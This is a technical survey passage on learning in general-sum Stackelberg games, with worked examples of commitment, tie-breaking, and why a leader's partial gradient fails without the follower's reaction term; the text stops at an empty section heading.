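# Policy-Gradient and Value-Based Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games

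## Leader-follower games and the learning methods applied to them

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy, and a follower sees the commitment and then chooses whatever is best for itself. The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg introduced the model in 1934 in *Marktform und Gleichgewicht* (*Market Structure and Equilibrium*), where the leader was a firm that fixed its output before its competitor did. Researchers have since applied it to highway tolls, auctions, security patrols and self-driving cars.

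Many of these situations involve a long sequence of decisions, and the players may learn the value of their choices only by making them. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves its behaviour from the rewards it collects, addresses such problems. Its standard methods assume a single decision-maker in a fixed environment, but a leader faces a follower who may change strategy whenever the leader does. The leader therefore has to optimise a payoff that depends on the solution to the follower's own optimisation problem.

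Von Stackelberg's market shows why moving first can raise a firm's profit. Two firms sell the same good at a price of 12 minus their combined output, and production costs nothing. If they choose simultaneously, each produces 4, the price is 4 and each earns 16. If one firm commits first, it can work out that its competitor will answer an output of $q$ with $(12-q)/2$, so its best choice is 6. The competitor then produces 3, the price falls to 3, and the leader earns 18 while the competitor earns 9. Once the competitor has settled on 3, the leader would earn more, 20.25, by cutting back to 4.5, but a competitor that expected this would not have settled on 3. The leader's advantage therefore depends on being unable to change its output. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, states the two requirements, that the leader cannot backtrack and that the follower sees the commitment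 before it moves.

### Commitment in a two-by-two game

Most of the theory is visible in a game small enough to write as a table. The leader picks a row and the follower picks a column. A pure strategy is a single row or column, and a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over them. Write $x$ for the leader's mixed strategy, $y$ for the follower's, and $A_{ij}$ and $B_{ij}$ for what the leader and the follower receive when row $i$ meets column $j$. Their expected payoffs are

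$$u_L(x,y)=\sum_{i,j}x_i\,y_j\,A_{ij},\qquad u_F(x,y)=\sum_{i,j}x_i\,y_j\,B_{ij}.$$

A best response to $x$ is any $y$ that maximises $u_F(x,y)$, and $BR(x)$ denotes the set of them. A Nash equilibrium, the usual solution when the players move simultaneously, is a pair of strategies each of which is a best response to the other. In a zero-sum game one player's gain is the other's loss, $B=-A$. In a general-sum game the payoffs need be neither opposed nor identical, as here, with the leader's payoff written first in each cell:

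| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Row 2 | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Row 1 gives the leader a higher payoff than row 2 in either column, so in simultaneous play the leader takes row 1. The follower expects that and takes column 1. This is the only Nash equilibrium, and the leader's payoff is 2.

If the leader commits to row 2, the follower prefers column 2, which gives it 1 instead of 0, and the leader gets 3. Announcing row 2 without committing to it would achieve nothing, because the leader would always be tempted to play row 1 instead and the follower would know it. Conitzer makes this point about the same game with the leader's payoffs lowered by one.

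The leader can do better still by mixing. Suppose it commits to row 1 with probability $p$ and row 2 with probability $1-p$. Column 1 is then worth $p$ to the follower and column 2 is worth $1-p$. If $p<1/2$, the follower chooses column 2 and the leader earns $4p+3(1-p)=3+p$. If $p>1/2$, the follower chooses column 1 and the leader earns only $2p+(1-p)=1+p$.

| Probability of row 1 | Follower's best response | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
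|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Column 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.25 | Column 2 | 3.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.49 | Column 2 | 3.49 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | Either | 3.5 or 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.51 | Column 1 | 1.51 | 0.51 |
| 1 | Column 1 | 2 | 1 |

The leader can get at most 3.5, at the exact point where the follower is indifferent, which is 1.5 more than its Nash payoff. Committing to row 2 accounts for 1 of this gain, and randomising adds the remaining 0.5. Garrido-Merchán (2026) works through the same table in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* and concludes that a leader restricted to deterministic policies captures none of the gain, but committing to row 2 is deterministic and gains 1. The follower's payoff falls from 1 at the Nash equilibrium to 0.5, and nothing in the definition prevents this loss.

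The optimum occurs where the follower is indifferent between columns because of how the leader's payoffs compare. While the follower plays column 2, the leader gets 4 from row 1 and only 3 from row 2, so it keeps shifting probability to row 1 until the follower is about to switch columns. The leader's payoff drops abruptly at that point, which is also where ordinary gradient ascent fails.

### When the follower is indifferent

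What happens at $p=1/2$ depends on a convention. In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, an indifferent follower picks the response that the leader likes most. In a weak one it picks the response that the leader likes least. The leader's values under the two conventions are

$$v_{\text{strong}}=\max_x\max_{y\in BR(x)}u_L(x,y),\qquad v_{\text{weak}}=\sup_x\min_{y\in BR(x)}u_L(x,y).$$

The strong and weak versions are also called optimistic and pessimistic, as *Computing a Pessimistic Stackelberg Equilibrium with Multiple Followers* notes. The weak version needs a supremum (the least upper bound) because a best commitment may not exist. In the running example, the leader gets 3.49 at $p=0.49$ and 3.499 at $p=0.499$, but only 1.5 at $p=1/2$ if the tie goes against it. The leader can therefore get arbitrarily close to 3.5 but never reach it.

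Assuming that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor makes almost no difference to the leader's payoff in most matrix games, because the leader can give up a small amount of payoff to make the response it wants the follower's unique best response. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (Leonardos and Melolidakis, 2016) sets out this argument, which goes back to Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir. It works whenever the game is non-degenerate, meaning that no mixed strategy has more pure best responses than the number of pure strategies it plays with positive probability. In such games the leader has a single equilibrium payoff.

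The argument fails when no small change in $p$ can break the tie. If the leader's payoffs stay as in the table but the follower receives zero in every cell, every column is a best response whatever the value of $p$. The leader then gets 4 from row 1 if a friendly follower chooses column 2, but only 2 if a hostile one chooses column 1. Von Stengel and Zamir proved that in such degenerate games the leader's equilibrium payoffs form a closed interval, here from 2 to 4, and that the leader can guarantee itself the lower end.

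The strong version remains the usual target. *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (2025), for instance, computes strong equilibria in games with many states. The tie-breaking convention matters more for a learning algorithm than the theory of non-degenerate games implies. A leader that can only estimate the follower's payoffs cannot tell exactly where the tie lies, and in the running example a small error in the wrong direction lowers the leader's payoff by about 2.

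### What commitment is worth

Von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* that a leader who commits to an optimal mixed strategy gets at least as much as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, provided the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor. Committing to a pure strategy can leave the leader worse off, as in rock-paper-scissors, where a leader who commits to rock loses to paper.

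Conitzer gives the intuition for why a leader that can commit does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium. Suppose the leader commits to $x$ from a Nash equilibrium $(x,y)$. Every column that $y$ uses with positive probability is a best response to $x$. A follower that breaks ties in the leader's favour picks the best response that gives the leader the highest payoff, which is at least the leader's average payoff under $y$. The leader therefore gets at least its Nash payoff by committing to $x$, and optimising over $x$ can only raise it. In a zero-sum game, commitment gives the leader no further gain because the two values are equal by the minimax theorem.

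Without the assumption that ties are broken in the leader's favour, a weaker result holds. The leader's interval of possible payoffs is still at least as favourable as the interval for Nash equilibrium. Von Stengel and Zamir extend the comparison to correlated equilibria, in which a mediator sends the players private recommendations that neither wants to disobey. Most of their conclusions fail with three or more players, which calls for caution in applications with one leader and many followers.

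Leonardos and Melolidakis also show that in a non-degenerate game, if a pure strategy is an optimal commitment, then that strategy and the follower's response form a Nash equilibrium. As in the example, if the leader preferred another row against the follower's current column, it could shift a little probability to that row without changing the follower's response, so the pure commitment would not be optimal. A leader whose best commitment gives it a higher payoff than any Nash equilibrium must therefore randomise. How much it gains by randomising varies from game to game, and Letchford, Korzhyk and Conitzer (2014) studied the extreme cases and the average over randomly drawn games.

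### Seeing the strategy or seeing the move

So far the follower has known the probability $p$ but not which row the leader would draw. Leonardos and Melolidakis trace this arrangement to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who used it to explain zero-sum games. Similarly, a burglar who has watched a guard for months knows how often the guard checks each door but not which door he will check next.

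Other followers see the realised action. A driver deciding whether to brake sees the car ahead change lanes, so the probability of a lane change no longer matters. In the running example, such a follower answers row 1 with column 1 and row 2 with column 2. The leader's expected payoff is $2p+3(1-p)=3-p$, which reaches its maximum of 3 at $p=0$, so randomising only lowers it. Playing each row with probability one half earns the leader 2.5, compared with 3.5 against a follower that knows only the probabilities.

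A follower that sees the leader's strategy chooses one mixed strategy $y$, whereas a follower that sees the leader's action chooses a rule that gives a response to each row. Papers on Stackelberg learning use both models, often under the same name, but values and guarantees from one do not apply to the other.

### Reinforcement learning with one decision-maker

The learning methods come from problems in which a single agent makes a sequence of decisions. A Markov decision process models such a problem with a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The next state depends only on the current state and action.

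Discounting makes rewards at different times comparable. A reward received $t$ steps from now counts $\gamma^t$ times its face value, for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so the agent maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t).$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 10.

A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. It is stationary if it depends only on the current state, not on the time or the history. With a single agent, some deterministic stationary policy is always optimal.

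The value function of a policy is the expected discounted reward from each starting state:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big].$$

Garrido-Merchán gives the example of a robot one step from its goal. Each attempt to move succeeds with probability 0.8, earning a reward of 1, and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. With $\gamma=0.9$, the value of its position satisfies $V=0.8+0.2\times0.9\times V$, which gives $V\approx0.976$. Most of the algorithms in the field solve equations like this one, in which the value appears on both sides.

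The Q-function gives the value of taking a particular action now and following the policy afterwards:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{\pi}(s').$$

It is more useful than $V$ for choosing actions, since an agent that knows the optimal Q-function, $Q^*$, only has to take the action with the highest entry. $Q^*$ satisfies the Bellman equation

$$Q^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a').$$

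An agent that knows $P$ and $r$ can use value iteration, which starts from any guess and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the guesses converge to $Q^*$.

Q-learning does the same job from experience, without knowing $P$ or $r$. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving $r$ and arriving in $s'$, the agent nudges one entry of its table towards the new evidence, with a step size $\eta$:

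$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\eta\Big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\Big].$$

Policy-gradient methods skip the table and adjust the policy itself. The policy $\pi_\theta$ has adjustable parameters $\theta$, for example the weights of a neural network, and its score $J(\theta)$ is the expected value over starting states. The agent climbs the slope, $\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\nabla J(\theta)$, where

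$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,Q^{\pi_\theta}(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

The agent makes an action more likely in proportion to the total reward that follows it. The gradient is an expectation over the agent's own experience, so the agent can estimate it without a model of the environment.

Such estimates are noisy. Actor-critic methods reduce the noise by learning a value function $V_w$, the critic, alongside the policy, the actor. After each step the critic computes how much better things went than it expected, and the actor adjusts accordingly:

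$$\delta=r+\gamma V_w(s')-V_w(s),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\delta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

Neither policy-gradient nor value-based learning is better in every respect. Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that policy gradients converge to a local optimum for many common kinds of policy and easily handle continuous actions, but can be slow because of noise. Q-learning may diverge when an approximation such as a neural network replaces the table of values. The Stackelberg versions of both families inherit these weaknesses.

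### Markov games and the leader's bilevel problem

A Markov game puts two players in the same changing environment. In each state the leader takes an action $a$ and the follower an action $b$. The next state follows $P(s'\mid s,a,b)$, and the players collect separate rewards $r_L(s,a,b)$ and $r_F(s,a,b)$. With a leader policy $\pi$ and a follower policy $\mu$, each player $i$ has its own value function,

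$$V_i^{\pi,\mu}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\mu}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma_i^t\,r_i(s_t,a_t,b_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big],\qquad i\in\{L,F\}.$$

The leader and follower may have different discount factors. A follower with $\gamma_F=0$, called myopic in the literature, maximizes only its immediate reward. The running example is a Markov game with one state and one step.

Kudo and Akimoto (2024), in *Policy Iteration for Two-Player General-Sum Stochastic Stackelberg Games*, use the follower that sees the policy. Their illustration is an online shop whose owner chooses page layouts, advertisements and bonuses while a customer decides what to buy. Once the owner has fixed a stationary policy $\pi$, the customer faces an ordinary Markov decision process. Its rewards are averages over the owner's random choices,

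$$r_F(s,\pi,b)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,r_F(s,a,b),$$

and its transition probabilities are averages of the same kind. The follower can therefore find a best response with any of the single-agent methods above.

The leader cannot treat the follower as part of a fixed environment, because changing the leader's policy in one state may change the follower's behavior in every other state from which play can reach that one. A deterministic policy may also not be optimal for the leader. In the two-by-two game, for example, the best commitment is to play each action with probability one half.

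Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Value Iteration for General-Sum Stackelberg Games*, instead let the follower see the leader's action in each state, so its policy takes the form $\mu(b\mid s,a)$. They also restrict both players to deterministic policies. This restriction doesn't hurt a leader whose action is visible in a one-shot game, but it can when there are several states. Suppose the follower first decides whether to enter a second state, and both players get zero if it stays out. In the second state, only the leader has a choice. It can grab, which gives it 10 and the follower −1, or share, which gives each of them 1. If the leader is sure to grab, the follower stays out. If the leader is sure to share, the follower enters and the leader gets 1. But if the leader commits to choosing each action with probability 1/2, the follower is indifferent about entering, because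 it must decide before it sees which action the leader takes. If the follower breaks the tie by entering, the leader's expected payoff is 5.5 before discounting.

Under either information structure the leader's problem has the same shape. Let $\theta$ be the parameters of the leader's policy and $\phi$ those of the follower's, and let $J_L(\theta,\phi)$ and $J_F(\theta,\phi)$ be their expected discounted payoffs from a given distribution over starting states. The leader solves

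$$\max_{\theta}\;J_L\big(\theta,\phi^*(\theta)\big)\qquad\text{where}\qquad \phi^*(\theta)\in\arg\max_{\phi}\,J_F(\theta,\phi).$$

This is a bilevel problem, an optimisation problem with another inside it. Under the strong convention, a follower with several best responses plays the one with the highest $J_L$. The leader's objective is $F(\theta)=J_L(\theta,\phi^*(\theta))$, its payoff as a function of its own policy alone, with the follower's best response substituted in. In the running example, $F$ is $3+p$ up to the tie and $1+p$ beyond it, as in the table.

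Evaluating $F$ at a single point requires solving the follower's entire Markov decision process, and improving $F$ also requires knowing how the solution changes with $\theta$. Policy-gradient methods for Stackelberg games try to estimate the gradient of $F$. Value-based methods give each player a Q-function and look for a leader-follower solution in each state.

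## Why a leader cannot simply follow its own gradient

A leader using a policy-gradient algorithm could ignore the follower's optimisation problem and treat the follower as part of the environment. It would estimate the gradient of its payoff with respect to its own policy and update the policy in that direction. This gives the partial gradient, the derivative of the leader's payoff with the follower's strategy held fixed. The gradient of the leader's objective $F$ is the total derivative, which also includes the effect of the follower's reaction.

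A leader that simply follows its own gradient can fail in four ways. It can ignore the follower's reaction, run into jumps in $F$, circle around the solution because both players are learning, or measure its payoff before the follower has settled. Fixing one of these problems often does not help with the others.

### The missing reaction

In von Stackelberg's market from the previous section, the leader produces $q_1$ and the follower produces $q_2$. The leader's profit is $q_1(12-q_1-q_2)$, so its partial gradient is $12-2q_1-q_2$. At the Stackelberg solution of (6, 3), this gradient is −3, so a leader that follows it will cut its output.

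Suppose the follower is as quick as it could possibly be, and moves to its exact best response, $(12-q_1)/2$, after every step the leader takes. The two derivatives are then

$$\text{partial gradient}=6-\tfrac{3}{2}q_1,\qquad \text{total derivative}=6-q_1.$$

They differ by $q_1/2$. For each extra unit the leader produces, the follower produces half a unit less, which props up the price on everything the leader sells. The partial gradient leaves this out, so it reaches zero at the Nash quantity of 4 instead of the Stackelberg quantity of 6. With a step size of 0.1, a leader that starts at the Stackelberg solution moves as follows:

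| Leader's steps | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 3.00 | 18.00 |
| 5 | 4.89 | 3.56 | 17.38 |
| 10 | 4.39 | 3.80 | 16.71 |
| 20 | 4.08 | 3.96 | 16.15 |
| Limit | 4.00 | 4.00 | 16.00 |

When the leader's action is between 4 and 6, the partial gradient and the total derivative of its profit have opposite signs, so every step along the partial gradient lowers its profit. Smaller steps slow this decline but don't prevent it.

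A faster follower would not help either, since this one already responds instantly. This is a problem for the common practice of dropping the reaction term from the leader's gradient and relying on the follower to learn faster. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this with a control network as the leader and a feature-learning network as the follower. It writes out both the direct term and the reaction term, then keeps only the direct one. Garrido-Merchán is right that training the follower to convergence between leader updates defines a different game from training both at the same rate, but the leader plays the first game well only if its gradient includes the reaction term.

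Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, simulated a larger version of this market with noisy gradients. The price was 100 minus total output, and the unit costs were 5 for the leader and 2 for the follower. When both firms followed their partial gradients, they settled at the Nash quantities of 30.67 for the leader and 33.67 for the follower. When the leader used the total derivative and learned more slowly than the follower, they settled at the Stackelberg quantities of 46 and 26, which raised the leader's profit by a little over a tenth.

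The same thing happens in Markov games. Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues (2026) built a small example in *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower*. The leader earns a reward of 1 each time the follower enters a certain state. The leader can then let the follower continue to a reward of its own or force it back to the start with a penalty of 1. Forcing it back looks attractive if the follower will keep returning regardless. A leader trained without the reaction term learned to force the follower back almost every time, and the follower responded by avoiding the state, so the leader earned nothing. With the reaction term, the leader learned to let the follower through almost every time.

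In *Sample-Efficient Hypergradient Estimation for Decentralized Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, Kudo, Tanabe and colleagues (2026) found a subtler version of this mistake in a game where the leader does best by sending the follower back some of the time. They recomputed the follower's response, with slight smoothing, after every leader update, so the mistake was not caused by the follower adapting too slowly. The leader that followed its partial gradient let the follower through about 40% of the time, and the follower then bypassed the leader's state on 53% of its opportunities. The leader that included the reaction term let the follower through about 53% of the time, and the follower almost never bypassed the state. The difference held across a wide range of training settings.

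In another of their tasks, the leader could steer the follower through a grid of 104 cells by placing penalties on cells. Each penalty lowered the leader's own reward, so it could help the leader only by changing the follower's route. With the least smoothing, the leader that ignored the follower's reactions placed no penalties and earned nothing. The partial gradient isn't always misleading, though. When the leader adjusted a building's insulation and airflow and the follower ran the heating, their interests largely coincided, and the same method improved steadily, but more slowly than the one with the reaction term.

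### Jumps in the leader's objective

In the two-by-two game of the previous section, the leader plays row 1 with probability $p$. Its objective is $3+p$ below $p=1/2$ and $1+p$ above it, so the slope is 1 on both sides. Gradient ascent from $p=0.2$ with a step size of 0.08 climbs to the edge and steps over it:

| Step | Probability of row 1 | Follower's response | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
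| 0 | 0.20 | Column 2 | 3.20 |
| 3 | 0.44 | Column 2 | 3.44 |
| 4 | 0.52 | Column 1 | 1.52 |
| 7 | 0.76 | Column 1 | 1.76 |
| 10 | 1.00 | Column 1 | 2.00 |

The leader ends at its Nash payoff of 2, when it could have had 3.5. The total derivative would have produced the same steps, because the follower's response is constant on each side of the tie and the reaction term is therefore zero wherever the derivative exists. Unlike in the quantity-setting market, the leader has the correct slope here, but following it still leads to the lower payoff.

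When the strategy is a single number $p$, a leader could reasonably keep a record and return to the best $p$ it had tried. With many rows, the strategies at which the follower's best responses tie form a surface. The leader may have to move along this surface to find the best point, but it cannot locate the surface from either derivative.

Such ties are typical of games where the leader gains by randomising. As long as the follower's response stays the same, the leader's payoff is linear in its mixed strategy, so it peaks at a corner of the region where that response is best. Each corner is either a pure strategy or a point where the follower is indifferent. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) proves that in almost all finite games the leader has a single optimal commitment. Either it is pure and the follower has only one best response to it, or it is mixed and the follower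 has another best response that leaves the leader strictly worse off.

They also bounded how often that loss is small. If the leader's payoffs come from a uniform distribution between $-W$ and $W$, the probability that the optimum is mixed and the loss is at most $\Delta$ is at most proportional to $\Delta/W$. Negligible losses are therefore rare when payoffs vary widely, though the loss need not be large in every game.

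The leader can stop just short of the tie and get nearly 3.5, as the previous section explained. But the closer it gets to the tie, the less the follower loses by making a mistake. At $p=0.49$, if the follower plays column 1 by mistake, it loses 0.02 and the leader loses 2.

A leader's objective can be discontinuous even when the actions are continuous. *Neural Operators Can Play Dynamic Stackelberg Games* (2024) gives an example, restated here in payoffs, in which the leader chooses $x$ and the follower chooses $y$, both between 0 and 1. The follower gets $-xy$ and the leader gets $y$. For any positive $x$, the follower picks $y=0$ and the leader gets nothing. At $x=0$ the follower is indifferent, and if it breaks the tie in the leader's favour, the leader gets 1. The leader's objective is then flat everywhere except at its best point, so a leader that starts at $x=0.5$ has a gradient of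 zero. The paper also shows that the follower's response is continuous if its problem is strongly concave, meaning that its payoff curves downward by at least some fixed amount. The follower in the quantity-setting market has such a payoff, which is why there were no jumps in that example.

The problem is harder with several followers, because they may have several equilibria among themselves. *Induced Stackelberg Equilibrium Seeking via Iterative Tikhonov Regularization* (2026) gives an example with two followers in which the leader observes one of their many equilibria at each step and updates on it. Standard gradient methods may then fail, since nothing determines which equilibrium the leader will see next. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) handles the jumps in the followers' responses by dividing the leader's strategies into regions within which no follower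 changes its action, and shows that the number of regions does not grow exponentially with the number of followers. Another approach smooths the follower's response, replacing each jump with a steep slope.

### Rotation

Sometimes the partial gradients vanish at the right point but the players never get there. Garrido-Merchán uses a game in which the leader's payoff is $xy$ and the follower's is $-xy$. The leader's partial gradient is $y$ and the follower's is $-x$, so both vanish at $x=y=0$. If both players step at once with step size $\eta$, the update is

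$$x\leftarrow x+\eta y,\qquad y\leftarrow y-\eta x.$$

The combined step $(\eta y,-\eta x)$ is at right angles to the line from the origin to $(x,y)$, so by Pythagoras each update multiplies the distance from the origin by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$. Starting from (0.5, 0.5) with a step size of 0.1, the distance grows from 0.707 to 0.907 in 50 steps. Cutting the step size to 0.01 and taking 500 steps still increases the distance to 0.725.

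A leader that anticipates one step of the follower's learning expects the follower to move to $y-\eta x$. It therefore maximises $x(y-\eta x)$, whose slope in $x$ is $y-2\eta x$. The extra term, $-2\eta x$, pulls $x$ towards zero, and after the same fifty steps the distance has fallen to 0.502.

Unlike the quantity-setting market, this game also becomes easier if the follower is fast. Suppose $y$ must lie between −1 and 1 and the follower always plays its best response, which is −1 when $x$ is positive and 1 when $x$ is negative. The leader's partial gradient then points towards zero from either side, so the leader gets within one step of the solution without any reaction term.

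Rotation also occurs when payoffs are not opposed. *Stackelberg Actor-Critic* (Zheng, Fiez and colleagues, 2021) treats the actor and the critic of a single-agent algorithm as the two players. In its smallest example, the actor chooses $\theta$ and earns a true reward of $-\theta^2/5$, which the critic approximates by $w\theta$. The actor maximises $w\theta$ and the critic minimises its squared error. With partial gradients, the pair circled the solution many times before converging, and using the total derivative removed the circling. When a bonus for randomness was added to the actor's objective, the two methods behaved much alike. How much a leader gains from anticipating the follower's response therefore depends on the shape of the payoffs.

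### A follower that has not settled

Without using formulas, a leader could change its strategy a little and keep the change if its payoff rises. This would measure $F$ directly, including the follower's reaction, but only if the follower had finished reacting.

Suppose the two firms are at the Nash point, each producing 4 and earning 16, and the leader tries producing 6. Before the follower reacts, the price falls to 2 and the leader earns only 12. If the follower then learns by gradient ascent with a step size of 0.1, the leader earns $18-6\times0.8^k$ after $k$ updates, which first exceeds 16 at the fifth update. A leader that gives up sooner will reject the change, even though its profit would eventually have approached 18.

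Small experiments suffer from the same bias. Suppose the leader always starts from a settled follower, changes its output slightly, and measures its payoff after $k$ follower updates. It has then captured only a fraction $1-0.8^k$ of the reaction term, and its measured slope reaches zero at

$$q_1=\frac{6}{1+0.5\times0.8^k}.$$

| Follower updates before measuring | Where the leader stops | Leader's profit once the follower settles |
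|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 16.00 |
| 1 | 4.29 | 16.53 |
| 5 | 5.16 | 17.64 |
| 10 | 5.69 | 17.95 |
| 20 | 5.97 | 18.00 |

If the leader does not wait, it again follows the partial gradient and ends up at the Nash quantity. Even a short wait recovers most of the gain in this market, but how long the leader should wait depends on how fast the follower learns, which the leader may not know.

Li and Han (2023) proved a general result of this kind in *Solving Strongly Convex and Smooth Stackelberg Games Without Modeling the Follower*. Their leader observes only the follower's approximately optimal response and estimates its own gradient from that. If $F$ is smooth and strongly concave, as it is here, the leader converges quickly to a neighbourhood of the optimum, but not to the optimum itself.

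The usual formula for the total derivative assumes that the follower is already at a best response, so knowing the formula is not enough when the follower is still learning. Fiez and colleagues justify using it in that case by making the leader's steps vanishingly small relative to the follower's. Zeng, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in Stackelberg Mean Field Games*, note that waiting for the follower to converge before every leader update may be infeasible in large or online problems. Kusaka and colleagues tested their method on two kinds of suboptimal follower, but their theory covers only optimal followers.

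### When the partial gradient is right

In two important classes of game, the leader can leave out the reaction term without any error. The term is a product of two quantities: how much the leader's payoff changes with the follower's strategy, and how fast the follower's strategy changes with the leader's. When the follower's best response $y^*$ lies in the interior of its options, its own payoff must be flat there, so $\partial u_F/\partial y=0$. If the leader's payoff is identical to the follower's or exactly opposed to it, it is flat in the same place:

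$$\frac{\partial u_L}{\partial y}\cdot\frac{dy^*}{dx}=\pm\frac{\partial u_F}{\partial y}\cdot\frac{dy^*}{dx}=0.$$

Economists call this an envelope argument. To see it at work, keep the market as it is and change only what the leader wants. The follower still maximises its own profit, and the firms are at (6, 3):

| What the leader maximises | Partial gradient | Total derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Its own profit | −3 | 0 |
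| The follower's losses | 3 | 3 |
| The follower's profit | −3 | −3 |

A leader maximizing its own profit must account for how the follower will react to a small change in the leader's action, because the follower's output is optimal for the follower and not for the leader. The leader can ignore this reaction when its only goal is to minimize or maximize the follower's profit, as in zero-sum and common-payoff games. General-sum games therefore require methods that those games don't need.

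The argument extends to followers whose responses are not smooth. Danskin's theorem concerns the maximum of a function over a fixed set of options. Under the generalised version used in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (2024), if every maximiser gives the same partial gradient, that is the gradient of the maximum. If the partial gradients differ, the maximum has a kink but doesn't jump. For example, if the leader in the two-by-two game receives the negative of the follower's payoff, its objective is $-\max(p,1-p)$. Gradient ascent climbs to the peak at $p=1/2$ from either side and then stays within a step of it.

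*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) trains a leader policy and a follower policy on human preferences, with one maximising and the other minimising the same function. Both use ordinary gradients with separate step sizes and no reaction term. The envelope argument supports omitting that term only when the follower is close to its best response. It does not rule out rotation, which occurs in the game with payoffs $xy$ and $-xy$.

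Danskin's theorem also requires that the leader's choice not change the follower's options. *Convex-Concave Min-Max Stackelberg Games* (2021) shows that the theorem fails otherwise. Suppose the leader sets a budget $x$, the follower spends $y\le x$ and receives $y$, and the leader receives $-y$. The leader's partial gradient is zero because $x$ doesn't appear in its payoff. But the follower always spends the whole budget, so the leader's objective is $-x$, whose slope is −1. An envelope theorem by Paul Milgrom and Ilya Segal covers such cases by accounting for the constraint.

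Zeng and colleagues propose a condition, gradient alignment, that falls between these special classes and the general case. They study one leader facing an infinitely large population of identical followers, and require that the leader's partial gradient and total derivative always form an acute angle and that neither be too large relative to the other. A leader that follows only its partial gradient then still improves its true objective, and they prove that it approaches a point where the total derivative is zero. This condition is weaker than the assumption in earlier work on such populations that the leader's reward does not depend on the followers' behaviour. It is still demanding, because the two derivatives must be zero at the same points. The quantity-setting market does not satisfy it, since the partial gradient is zero at 4 and the total derivative at 6.

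## Differentiating through the follower's best response

A leader that knows the follower's payoff function can compute the reaction term without waiting for the follower to react. At an interior best response, the slope of the follower's payoff with respect to its own strategy is zero. If the leader moves a little and the follower re-optimises, that slope must be zero again, which determines how far the follower moves.

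Take two strategies that are single numbers, and let $y^*(x)$ be the follower's best response to $x$. Then

$$\frac{\partial u_F}{\partial y}\big(x,y^*(x)\big)=0\quad\text{for every }x.$$

Differentiating this condition with respect to $x$ gives a direct effect and an effect through the follower's own movement, and the two must cancel:

$$\frac{\partial^2u_F}{\partial x\,\partial y}+\frac{\partial^2u_F}{\partial y^2}\cdot\frac{dy^*}{dx}=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\frac{dy^*}{dx}=-\Big(\frac{\partial^2u_F}{\partial y^2}\Big)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2u_F}{\partial x\,\partial y}.$$

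The implicit function theorem guarantees that a differentiable response exists near any point where the slope is zero and $\partial^2u_F/\partial y^2$ is not. The chain rule then gives the total derivative:

$$\frac{dF}{dx}=\frac{\partial u_L}{\partial x}+\frac{\partial u_L}{\partial y}\cdot\frac{dy^*}{dx}.$$

In the quantity-setting market, the follower's profit is $q_2(12-q_1-q_2)$. Its second derivative in $q_2$ is −2 and its mixed derivative is −1, so $dq_2^*/dq_1=-1/2$. Each extra unit from the follower costs the leader $q_1$, because it lowers the price by 1 on everything the leader sells. At the Stackelberg solution of (6, 3), the partial gradient is −3 and the total derivative is

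$$-3+(-6)\times\big(-\tfrac12\big)=0.$$

For policies with many parameters, the same steps give

$$\nabla F(\theta)=\nabla_\theta J_L-\nabla^2_{\theta\phi}J_F\,\big(\nabla^2_{\phi\phi}J_F\big)^{-1}\,\nabla_\phi J_L,$$

evaluated at $\phi=\phi^*(\theta)$. The matrix $\nabla^2_{\phi\phi}J_F$, the follower's Hessian, holds the second derivatives of the follower's payoff in its own parameters.

The formula does not apply to the two-by-two game because the follower's payoff is linear in its own mixed strategy, so the second derivative is zero and has no inverse. The method requires the follower's payoff to be curved in its own strategy. It also extends to several followers. *Coordinating Followers to Reach Better Equilibria* (2021) differentiates through the equilibrium that the followers reach among themselves, and shows how to get an unbiased gradient even when they reach one of several equilibria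 at random.

### Differential Stackelberg equilibrium

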